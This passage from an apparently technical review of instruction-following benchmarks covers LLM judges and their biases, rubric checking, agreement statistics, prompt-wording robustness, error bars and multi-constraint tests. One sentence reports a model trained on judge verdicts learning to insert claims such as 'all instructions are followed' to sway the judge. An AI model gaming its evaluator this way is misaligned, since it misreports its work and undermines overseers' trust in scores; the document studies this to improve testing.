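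Judges did worst, and were furthest behind people, on constraints about style and situation, which are the ones testers most need a judge for. Numerical and format constraints were easier. Judges also did worse when an instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the responses. A judge that worked well on last year's models may therefore miss the subtler failures of newer models.

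Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash's ranking score fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and GLM-4.6's from 0.422 to 0.270. Gemini 3 Flash's whole loss came from multi-turn conversations and system prompts. On single requests, it did slightly better without the checklist (0.589 versus 0.561). This suggests the checklist helps mostly by collecting instructions scattered over a long context.

Wen and colleagues looked separately at instructions where the system prompt often conflicts with the user and should take priority. Without a checklist, 14 of 16 judges had a negative correlation on these because they tended to favour the response that obeyed the user. A rubric can avoid this by stating which instruction applies.

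### Order, length and a model's own output

*ComplexIF* summarises earlier studies that found judges tend to favour the first of two responses, the longer response, and text they generated themselves.

Order bias is the easiest bias to deal with. A tester can present each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes, or shuffle the order, as Wen and colleagues did. Rubrics that ask yes-or-no questions about a single response avoid this bias, which is one advantage they have over comparisons.

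Length bias is harder to remove because longer responses may be better. A benchmark can at least ensure that length doesn't predict which response is better. In IF-RewardBench, the better response is the longer one in 49.35% of pairs, so always choosing the longer response would do no better than guessing. Rubrics probably reduce the bias but may not eliminate it, since a long response gives a lenient judge more text that might fit a criterion.

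Testing whether a model prefers its own output requires comparing its scores with those of other judges, because a high score it gives itself may be deserved. In *ComplexIF*, GPT-OSS 120B gave its own responses a pass rate 2.8 points above the average from two other judges. The gap was even larger for Qwen3.5 4B (3.9 points) and Qwen3 32B (3.0 points), so it doesn't by itself show self-preference. GPT-OSS 120B scored weak models higher than the other judges did and strong ones lower, and its score for itself fits that pattern.

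A response can also contain text that misleads the judge. When He et al. used a judge's verdicts to train a model, the model began to include remarks such as "all instructions are followed" in its responses. A tester can look for such remarks and check whether deleting them changes the verdict.

### Combining programs and judges

Rubrics usually mix criteria that need a judge with others that a program could check. The soup recipe might have to be in a grandmother's voice and under 200 words. A language model is a poor tool for checking the word limit. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

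Their system, NSVIF, divides the work automatically. "Neuro-symbolic" in their title means that it combines a neural network with formal logic:

1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "use a table or a list, and keep a positive tone" becomes $(A \lor B) \land C$.
2. The model sorts the constraints into those that code can check and those that depend on meaning.
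3. For each constraint of the first kind it writes a Python program. For each of the second kind it writes a short question for a judge. If a program keeps crashing after several repairs, a judge takes over.
4. A logic solver puts the verdicts into the formula and returns "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

Su and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge, with and without NSVIF, on 820 responses, of which 391 complied with their instructions and 429 did not. Without NSVIF, GPT-4.1 gave one verdict on the whole instruction and accepted 347 of the 429 bad responses. Its F1 score was 69.1%, hardly better than the 64.6% it would get by accepting everything. With NSVIF, it accepted only 23 bad responses and rejected 18 good ones, for an F1 score of 94.8%.

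Checking constraints with code accounts for less than half of this gain. A version that split up the instruction and used the solver, but asked the model about every constraint, reached 84.0%. So about 15 of the 26 points came from asking about each constraint separately and combining the answers by logic, and about 11 came from replacing some of those questions with programs.

The benefit would probably be smaller on a typical rubric. Eight of the ten constraint types in this test are suited to checking by a program. Su and colleagues chose the other two, tone and topic, because they are among the least subjective. In *ComplexIF*, programs decided only 2,044 of the 10,003 rubric items.

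The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF's F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain judge. The model sorted constraints wrongly in 508 of the 820 instructions. For instance, it checked whether a text was about education by writing a program that searched for the word "education". But the F1 scores make NSVIF look worse than it was, because the plain judge got its score by accepting nearly everything. NSVIF still gave more correct verdicts (60.4% against 54.1%).

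Someone with a fixed set of prompts can avoid many of these errors by deciding in advance which criteria a program will check and writing the programs by hand. This would also have prevented all 23 wrong acceptances with GPT-4.1, where the model altered the response while copying it into the checker and the altered version complied.

### Agreement beyond chance

A common way to show that a judge is reliable is to report how often it agrees with a person or with another judge. This can be misleading when most criteria pass. Suppose two judges each give verdicts on the same 200 criteria:

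| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 184 | 5 |
| Judge A: not met | 5 | 6 |

They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%. But each judge passes 94.5% of the criteria, so they would agree most of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated judges with these pass rates would both say "met" with probability $0.945^2 = 0.893$ and both say "not met" with probability $0.055^2 = 0.003$, so $p_e = 0.896$. That gives

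$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.896}{1 - 0.896} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.52 is only moderate. It is this low because, of the 16 cases in the table where at least one judge found a violation, both judges found one in only 6. If each judge had passed half of the criteria, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

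Real judges give similar figures. In *ComplexIF*, pairs of judges agreed on 92.7% to 94.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64. The human annotators of IF-RewardBench initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67, so requiring a kappa of 0.9 from a judge model on subjective criteria would be unrealistic.

Kappa depends on the pass rate, so a tester should report the pass rate with it and be careful about comparing kappas from different benchmarks. Kappa also measures agreement, not accuracy, so two judges that miss the same violations can have a high kappa. For this reason, at least some of the comparison has to be with people.

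### Choosing and reporting a judge

Some practical rules follow from this evidence.

- Give everything countable to a program, and ask the judge only about the rest.
- Test candidate judges on human-labelled responses to the actual prompts, and choose by how well they find violations. With 100 real violations, the share that a judge catches has a 95% margin of error of up to about 10 points. If only 10% of criteria fail, that takes about 1,000 labels. Adding responses from weaker models gets there faster, but their violations may be easier to spot.
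- Leave the judge's reasoning mode on if it has one, and consider taking a majority vote. In IF-RewardBench, turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.284, while a majority of five verdicts raised it to 0.484. Qwen3-32B gained much less from voting, and neither model improved with more than seven votes.
- Where possible, use a judge from a different developer than the models under test, or add a second judge and report both scores.
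- Report the judge's exact version and settings, its full prompt, the rubrics and the rule for combining verdicts. Compare scores only under the same judge, since changing it moved scores by 5 to 9 points in *ComplexIF*.
- Keep the responses. As *Instruction Capacity* points out, nobody can repeat the measurement once the judge's version is no longer available. A judge with downloadable weights avoids that problem, and saved responses allow a tester to score old and new models again with a new judge.

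## Checking that a score is stable

A score comes from one run on one set of prompts. It would probably change if the tester ran the prompts again, reworded them or wrote new ones. Anyone who uses a score to choose between models needs to know how large those changes are likely to be.

### Ten versions of every prompt

IFEval words each request in only one way, so a pass may depend on details that users would vary. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts that limit response length and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. They found that Qwen3-8B could fail many of the prompts after a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610".

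They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts (after correcting the flawed ones). A language model wrote three variants of each kind. For a prompt that asks for a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words, they look like this:

- Rephrasing changes only the wording, for example to "the post should be at least 400 words long".
- Distractor addition appends a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.
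- Reconfiguration changes the value in the constraint, for example to "around 450 words". If there is no value to change, as with "answer in JSON", it changes the task instead.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, screened the variants with the code of IFEval's checking functions in its prompt. Dong and colleagues tested it on 3,000 variants with deliberate errors, and it caught all but three.

Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes the original and all nine variants. For $N$ prompts with $k$ versions each,

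$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the response to version $j$ of prompt $i$ meets every constraint under strict checking, and 0 otherwise. A single failure among the ten versions makes the product zero.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 lost the smallest share of its score and Qwen3-0.6B the largest:

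| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The order of the models changed too. Gemma-3-27B was 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten versions.

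These drops overstate the effect of wording, because passing all ten versions of a prompt is harder than passing one, even for a model unaffected by wording. If GPT-5 passed each version independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten for only 66% of prompts. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

Dong and colleagues also ran the same prompt ten times for four models, which gives a fairer baseline. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten runs for 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. The different versions therefore cause more failures than chance alone would. The reruns also used a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), which if anything should have made them less consistent.

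Rewording accounts for only a small part of Llama's fall, though. Its score dropped by 3 points when it also had to pass the three rephrasings, but by about 12 points with either the three distractor variants or the three reconfigured ones. Those variants change what the model has to do, so they test more than stability under rewording. Reliability also depends on the type of constraint. Across six strong models, the score for adding a title fell only from 99.1% on one version to 96.0% over ten, while the score for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7% to 38.7%.

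### One requirement in several wordings

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of wording more strictly. The audit gave 13 models 100 short factual tasks, such as naming the largest planet, and required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The phrasing of the requirement changed while the task, target and checker stayed the same. Each model answered every version three times. The pass rates below are averages over 11 models, because the saved answers from two Gemini models were too short to be informative.

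| Wording | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
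| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Negative wording doesn't explain the pattern, since "do not fail to" did as well as the plain instruction. In another test with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain instruction. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain it either. All five annotators agreed that "no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet that wording scored about 12 points below the plain one.

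The size and direction of the effect depend on the constraint. Across six models, an "avoid" wording lowered the pass rate from 89.4% to 80.6% when the answer had to be 8 to 12 words long. It lowered the rate from 77.4% to 44.3% when the answer had to contain a keyword exactly once, but raised it from 13.1% to 20.6% when the output had to be in JSON.

Rankings also changed. Under "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth (80.7% to 24.0%), DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third, and 24.1% of the pairs of models that were not tied swapped order. Some pairs would have swapped without any change of wording, since 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order when Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice. The 24.1% is well above that 9%, but the mildest of the five alternative wordings in the ranking analysis reversed only 7.4% of pairs, no more than the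 rerun did.

Few people would write "Use no word count except 8", and exact word counts are hard for most models, so these results are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of everyday error. A tester can get a more relevant estimate by writing three or four natural wordings of the constraints and reporting the average and lowest scores.

### How large a lead has to be

The pairs that swapped places between two identical runs show that chance alone can reorder models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have written. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error and the 95% interval are

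$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

At a pass rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.4 points on IFEval's 541 prompts and ±4.5 points on IFBench's 300. If only the two models' overall scores are available, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. For two models near 80%, the 95% interval for the difference is ±4.8 points on IFEval and ±6.4 on IFBench. A two-point lead on IFEval, about 11 prompts, is within that interval, so a single run isn't enough to show which model is better.

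The formula fails for scores near 0% and 100%. For example, it would give a perfect score an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that computes it.

Variants of the same prompt are not independent. A model that fails one is likely to fail others, so the 5,410 prompts in IFEval++ contain less information than 5,410 unrelated ones. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating all versions of a prompt as one group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

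### Comparing models prompt by prompt

When two models answer the same prompts, a tester can get a narrower interval from the difference on each prompt. Some prompts are hard for both models and some are easy for both. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. In Miller's notation,

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

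where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on a prompt. The more the models tend to pass and fail the same prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference.

For pass-or-fail scores, the calculation needs only the prompts on which the models disagree. Suppose model A passes 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and model B passes 422. A alone passes 36 prompts and B alone passes 25. The standard error of the difference is

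$$\frac{\sqrt{(36 + 25) - (36 - 25)^2/541}}{541} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

so A's lead is 2.0 ± 2.8 points, compared with ± 4.8 from the overall scores. This interval still includes zero. If the models had disagreed on only 25 prompts, split 18 to 7, the same lead would be 2.0 ± 1.8 points, just enough to separate them.

Published reports seldom include results for each prompt, but the paired standard error of a difference can still be estimated roughly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. On IFEval at 80%, that means about ±3.4 points for the difference. This rule of thumb is less certain for instruction following because Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, mostly in areas such as coding and mathematics.

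*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a lead of this size. Its method for generating several pieces of text at once scored 2.2 points (12 prompts) higher on IFEval than ordinary training, with one run of each. Wang's rule gives an interval of about ±3.9 points. The lead would be significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than 38 prompts, which is possible because both started from the same model. The result is better evidence that the faster method did not greatly harm instruction following than that it improved it.

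An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. By Wang's rule, that is 4.8 points on 541 prompts and 6.5 on 300, so IFEval will usually miss a true difference of two points.

When many models are compared, some differences appear by chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. Chandrahas corrected for this in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, although a paired test might have found some of them significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

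### What repeated runs add

Running the same prompts several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in a model's responses, but it does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, where the prompts' difficulty is evenly spread, two runs cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Error bars based only on the spread between reruns are too narrow because they leave out the variation from the choice of prompts.

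Averaging helps more when combined with paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points with neither method, 8 with paired comparison and 2 to 4 with both.

Setting the temperature to zero makes reruns nearly identical, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At zero, the model may always pass a prompt that it otherwise passes 60% of the time, which hides the uncertainty and can change the average score.

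### Settings to hold fixed and report

Comparable scores always require the same scoring rules. Whether the models also need identical generation settings depends on the purpose, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A test of one particular prompt should keep the settings constant. A test of the best a model can do may need settings that suit each model. In both cases, readers need to know these six:

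- **Chat template.** This is the set of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the response. Some templates, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default system prompt if the tester supplies none. Dong and colleagues found that assigning the model a persona in the system prompt lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.
- **Temperature.** Some services don't let testers choose it. Zhan and colleagues used 0.2 for nine models and whatever the service accepted for the other four, so they warn against comparing absolute pass rates across providers.
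- **Reasoning effort.** More reasoning usually improved reliability on IFEval++, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it had negative effects for Qwen3-32B.
- **Output limit.** A response that reaches the limit loses its ending, and with it any required closing phrase. A reasoning model may use up the limit before it starts its answer. Limits vary a lot: the multi-token study allowed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) on IFEval, while *ComplexIF* allowed 8,192 on IFBench, with reasoning off.
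- **Strict or loose check.** The report should also say which pass rate it gives. The "IFEval score" in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) is the average of all four.
- **Empty answers.** An empty response, like the dummy answer "AAA", could pass a careless checker. Leaving empty responses out can raise a score too. About 10% of the saved answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the wording audit were empty. Zhan and colleagues had not kept the raw responses, so they could not rule out a fault in their own software.

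### A short reporting checklist

A report of an instruction-following score should include:

- the benchmark's version, the number of prompts and any corrections to them
- the model's exact version, the date of the test and the six settings above
- the type of pass rate, the raw counts and a 95% interval
- the number of runs and how the tester combined them
- for each comparison, the difference with its paired interval, and how many prompts each model alone passed
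- the number of comparisons made, including any left out of the report
- the average and lowest scores over several natural wordings
- the number of empty, cut-off and refused responses
- the raw responses and the result for every prompt, so that others can make paired comparisons with new models.

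## Testing many instructions at once and over long conversations

Most prompts in IFEval and IFBench contain one or two constraints. A deployed system prompt may contain dozens, and the model has to keep following them throughout a conversation. Models fail such prompts more often. This may be because there are more constraints to miss, even if the model meets each one as often as before, or because the added constraints make each one harder to meet. The prompt-level pass rate falls in both cases, but the constraint-level pass rate falls only in the second, so a tester needs both rates to tell the two cases apart.

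### How failures add up

If a model meets each of $k$ constraints with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that it meets all of them is

$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

| Constraint-level rate | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
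| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a model meets each constraint independently 90% of the time, it would pass 59% of prompts with five constraints and 35% of prompts with ten. Small differences between models in the per-constraint rate also become large differences in the prompt-level rate. With ten constraints, raising the per-constraint rate from 95% to 99% would raise the prompt-level rate from 60% to 90%.

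If the constraints differ in difficulty, $p^k$ becomes the product of their individual probabilities, and the choice of constraints can matter as much as their number. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o met 15 types of constraint given one at a time. The rates ranged from 62% for one of the character-count constraints to 100% for titles, quotation marks and a ban on commas. Multiplying these rates gives a joint success rate of 95% for the five easiest types that can be combined and 28% for the five hardest.

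The same benchmark tested GPT-4o with up to ten constraints at once. In the results that *Instruction Capacity* quotes, the constraint-level rate fell from 94% with one constraint to 85% with ten, and the prompt-level rate fell from 94% to 21%. The independence formula gives $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, for ten constraints, close to the measured 21%. If the model had still met 94% of constraints, the formula would have given 54%. So adding constraints both gave the model more chances to fail and made each constraint harder to meet. The checking method mattered even more. When a judge model, rather than programs, checked the responses, the pass rate at ten constraints was 66%.

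### How ComplexIF builds its tasks

*ComplexIF*, from November 2026, combines several constraints with multi-turn conversations. Its researchers built the part that programs can check as follows:

1. A language model takes a request from an older benchmark and strips out its constraints, which leaves a bare topic.
2. The pipeline draws one to three constraints from IFBench's list, avoiding a few that can't be combined with others.
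3. A model that plays the user plans four to ten messages about the topic. The first constraint goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model rewords each constraint to sound natural, and a program discards the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant, while the simulated user adapts its planned messages to the replies.
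5. The model playing the assistant then writes up to eight versions of the final response. The task survives only if at least one version meets every constraint.

The models under test receive the finished conversation and write only the last response, which must meet all the constraints stated along the way.

The filter in the last step removes impossible combinations, but a task counts as "solvable" if a strong model succeeds just once in eight attempts, which doesn't imply that any model succeeds reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 235 of the 1,245 tasks, passed only 31.5% of the full set with one attempt at each. In an analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36% went unsolved by all 14 models tested.

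The other part of the benchmark, the rubric split, has 1,471 tasks with constraints on meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks on new topics, following the structure of AdvancedIF's prompts. Each task has 1 to 20 criteria.

### What the 14 models achieved

The table shows prompt-level pass rates on the checkable tasks for five of the models and the average of all 14.

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | All tasks |
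|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

The average constraint-level rate was 33.4% in tasks with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three. Since this rate did not fall overall, the falling pass rates come from tasks having more constraints to miss, at least up to three.

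Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate by 12 points for Qwen3.5 9B (to 28.0%) and by 15 points for the 27B version (to 37.6%), but it made responses about eight times as long. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. The main ranking can't show how far open models are behind, because the proprietary models had reasoning on and nearly all the open ones had it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the main results.

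On the rubric split, averaged over three judges, the models met 90.6% of individual criteria, and their prompt-level rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. The average prompt-level rate across the 14 models was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (the rank correlation between any two was at least 0.97), so the split is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they comply.

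### Why the independence formula predicts too steep a fall

If models in *ComplexIF* passed or failed each constraint independently, the average pass rate at three constraints would be $0.334^3$, or 3.7%. The actual rate was 12.5%, more than three times as high.

One reason for the gap is averaging over models. Cubing the average success rate gives a lower figure than averaging the models' cubed rates, because strong models contribute a disproportionate share of joint successes. Assuming independence, the predicted joint success rate is 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.4% for Qwen3 32B. The average of these predictions over all 14 models is 5.0%, so averaging over models explains only a small part of the gap.

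Filtering also has a small effect. A three-constraint task was kept only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met all three constraints in a single response, so the filter removes hard constraints from these tasks more often than from single-constraint tasks. That would explain why models met 37.6% of the constraints in three-constraint tasks but only 33.4% in single-constraint tasks, although the researchers also rebalanced the mix of tasks after filtering. Cubing each model's rate from the three-constraint tasks and averaging the results gives 6.2%.

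The remaining six points or so arise because constraints differ in difficulty and hard ones tend to occur in the same tasks. Suppose a model meets half of all constraint types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If a tester pairs them at random, the model passes 25% of the pairs, which is the $0.5^2$ expected from its average pass rate of 50%. If the tester only pairs easy types with easy ones and hard types with hard ones, it passes 41%. A topic that makes every constraint easier or harder has the same effect. *ComplexIF* reports that every model did better than expected under independence, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three, and attributes this to some tasks making every constraint in them hard to meet.

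The gap between the actual and predicted pass rates is even larger in the rubric split. In the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 criteria, models met about 84% of the criteria. If meeting one criterion were independent of meeting the others, the pass rate would be about 6%, but it was 28.3%.

This also affects how to compare models. Most of the models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate at three constraints, and *ComplexIF* concludes that stronger models are mostly no more robust to added constraints. But if a model's chance of meeting each constraint were independent of the others, a stronger model should keep more of its rate. Claude Opus 4.6 would keep 17% and Qwen3 32B 3%, whereas they actually kept 38% and 26%. The similar shares therefore depend partly on how difficulty clusters in this benchmark and may not hold elsewhere. Someone who wants to know how a model handles eight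 constraints should test it with eight, because $p^k$ can be several times too low or, as the next tests show, far too high.

### From ten instructions to hundreds

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, had 20 models write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity*, even the best model included only 68% of the keywords when given 500. Some reasoning models, such as o3, were nearly perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When there were many keywords, most errors were omissions. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

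Including one keyword is easy, but fitting hundreds into a coherent report becomes harder with each added keyword. A model's score therefore depends on both how many instructions it can keep track of and how hard the writing task has become.

*Instruction Capacity*, from October 2026, tries to separate the two with instructions that can't interfere with one another. The prompt contains a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", each for a different word. The model must copy the stream and make the replacements, and a program compares every replacement with the correct one. The study ran 2,958 such requests on GPT-4o mini, which gave 642,430 replacements to score.

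Performance in the study declined as the number of rules grew, even when the rules didn't conflict. Each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.43, enough to reduce a 95% success rate to about 93%. A rule's position in the list also mattered. Performance was about equal across the first eight rules and clearly worse for rules 65 to 128.

The number of rules alone was a poor measure of load. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing. It got nearly all of them right when the text had 64 different words, even though that text was longer. In a third of all requests, the model lost its place in the text or stopped early. How often this happened depended on the text's length and the share of words to replace, but not on the number of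 rules.

The study's headline figure is a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy under light conditions, and 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. This capacity is the number of rules at which the losses attributed to all the rules in the list add up to the model's margin above 95%. It is easily misread as the number at which the model starts getting 5% of replacements wrong. By the study's equations, a single replacement under the lightest conditions would still be almost certain to succeed with 128 rules. The capacity could be useful for ranking models, but so far it has been calculated for only one small and fairly old model.

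*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used instructions closer to ordinary prompts. It asked models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same (a word range, a number of paragraphs, an opening word, a closing sentence and no exclamation marks), and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often the response followed all the rules.

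| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

In this test, scores fell more steeply than they would have if the model followed each rule independently. Claude Sonnet 5's score at ten rules implies that it met about 99.4% of them, which would give 77% at 40 rules and 60% at 80, but it scored 24% and 0%. The added word rules were also easier on average than the five fixed ones, which should have made the fall smaller. So either the individual rules became harder to follow, or they interfered with one another, for example because an essay of limited length has only so much room for required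 words.

Eliav also varied the rules' format (Markdown, plain text, prose or a table) and placement (the system prompt or the user's message). Beyond 80 rules, the prompt-level rate can't show much about the effect of either, because nearly every score is zero. The share of rules followed never differed by more than about 5 points between Markdown and plain text, and neither was consistently better across models. Placement mattered somewhat more, but the direction of its effect varied by model. At 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised the share followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini Flash also did much worse when 40 or 80 rules were given in prose or a table, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. A tester who tries only one format could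 mistake such a fault for a limit on how many rules the model can follow.

### Do added instructions get in each other's way?

A model may fail a long list of constraints because the constraints are hard to satisfy together. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, argue that this explains part of the decline. They distinguish hard conflicts, which no response could resolve, from soft conflicts, where two constraints are difficult but possible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any word.

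The ScaledIF benchmark takes 538 requests from IFEval and gives each one ten constraints, with rules that prevent direct contradictions. Its easier versions have some of those constraints deleted at random. Llama-3.3-70B met 88% of constraints when each request had two and 66% when each had ten, so individual constraints became harder to meet as more were added.

To measure soft conflict, Elder and colleagues gave a model each pair of constraints on its own and counted how often it failed at least one of the two. They summed the counts for all pairs in a prompt and divided by the number of constraints. The average score rose from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten, which they took as evidence that larger sets contain more conflict.

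However, the rise follows from the formula. A prompt with $k$ constraints has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so dividing the total by $k$ makes the score grow in proportion to $k-1$ even if every pair is equally difficult. Dividing the reported scores by $k-1$ gives 0.24, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23 for two, four, six, eight and ten constraints. The average pair was no more difficult in the larger sets, as expected after random deletion.

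The score also counts any failure as conflict, including failures on a constraint that the model can't meet even alone. If the model meets 88% of constraints independently, it will fail at least one of a pair 23% of the time without any conflict at all, which is close to 0.24. To isolate conflict, a tester would have to measure each constraint alone and subtract:

$$\text{conflict}_{ij} = p_i \, p_j - p_{ij}$$

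where $p_{ij}$ is the share of responses that meet both constraints. A positive value means that the pair is harder than its parts suggest.

A coding test in *When Instructions Multiply* gives better evidence of conflict. It has six style rules, one of which limits the number of characters in a line. *Instruction Capacity* quotes the test's results for a limit of 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed this rule 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 99% to 20%. Compounding can't explain these drops, because the figures are pass rates for a single rule. The other rules include a licence notice and a requirement on the length of variable names, both of which could easily make lines longer.

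Conflict can't be the whole explanation either, since GPT-4o mini got worse when given more replacement rules that were unrelated to each other. The ScaledIF results also show that a model's first attempt is often not the best it can do. When Llama-3.3-70B rewrote its ten-constraint responses five times and a program picked the best version, the share of constraints met rose from 66% to 75%. At least the constraints met only after rewriting were compatible with those the response already met, or with enough of them to raise the total.

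### Constraints inside constraints

Many real prompts specify a structure and set rules for its parts. A user might want a news brief as a JSON object with a headline of at most 60 characters and three bullet points of at most 15 words each. If a prompt requires a word in a particular section, an ordinary checker that searches the whole response could find the word in a different section and count the instruction as followed.

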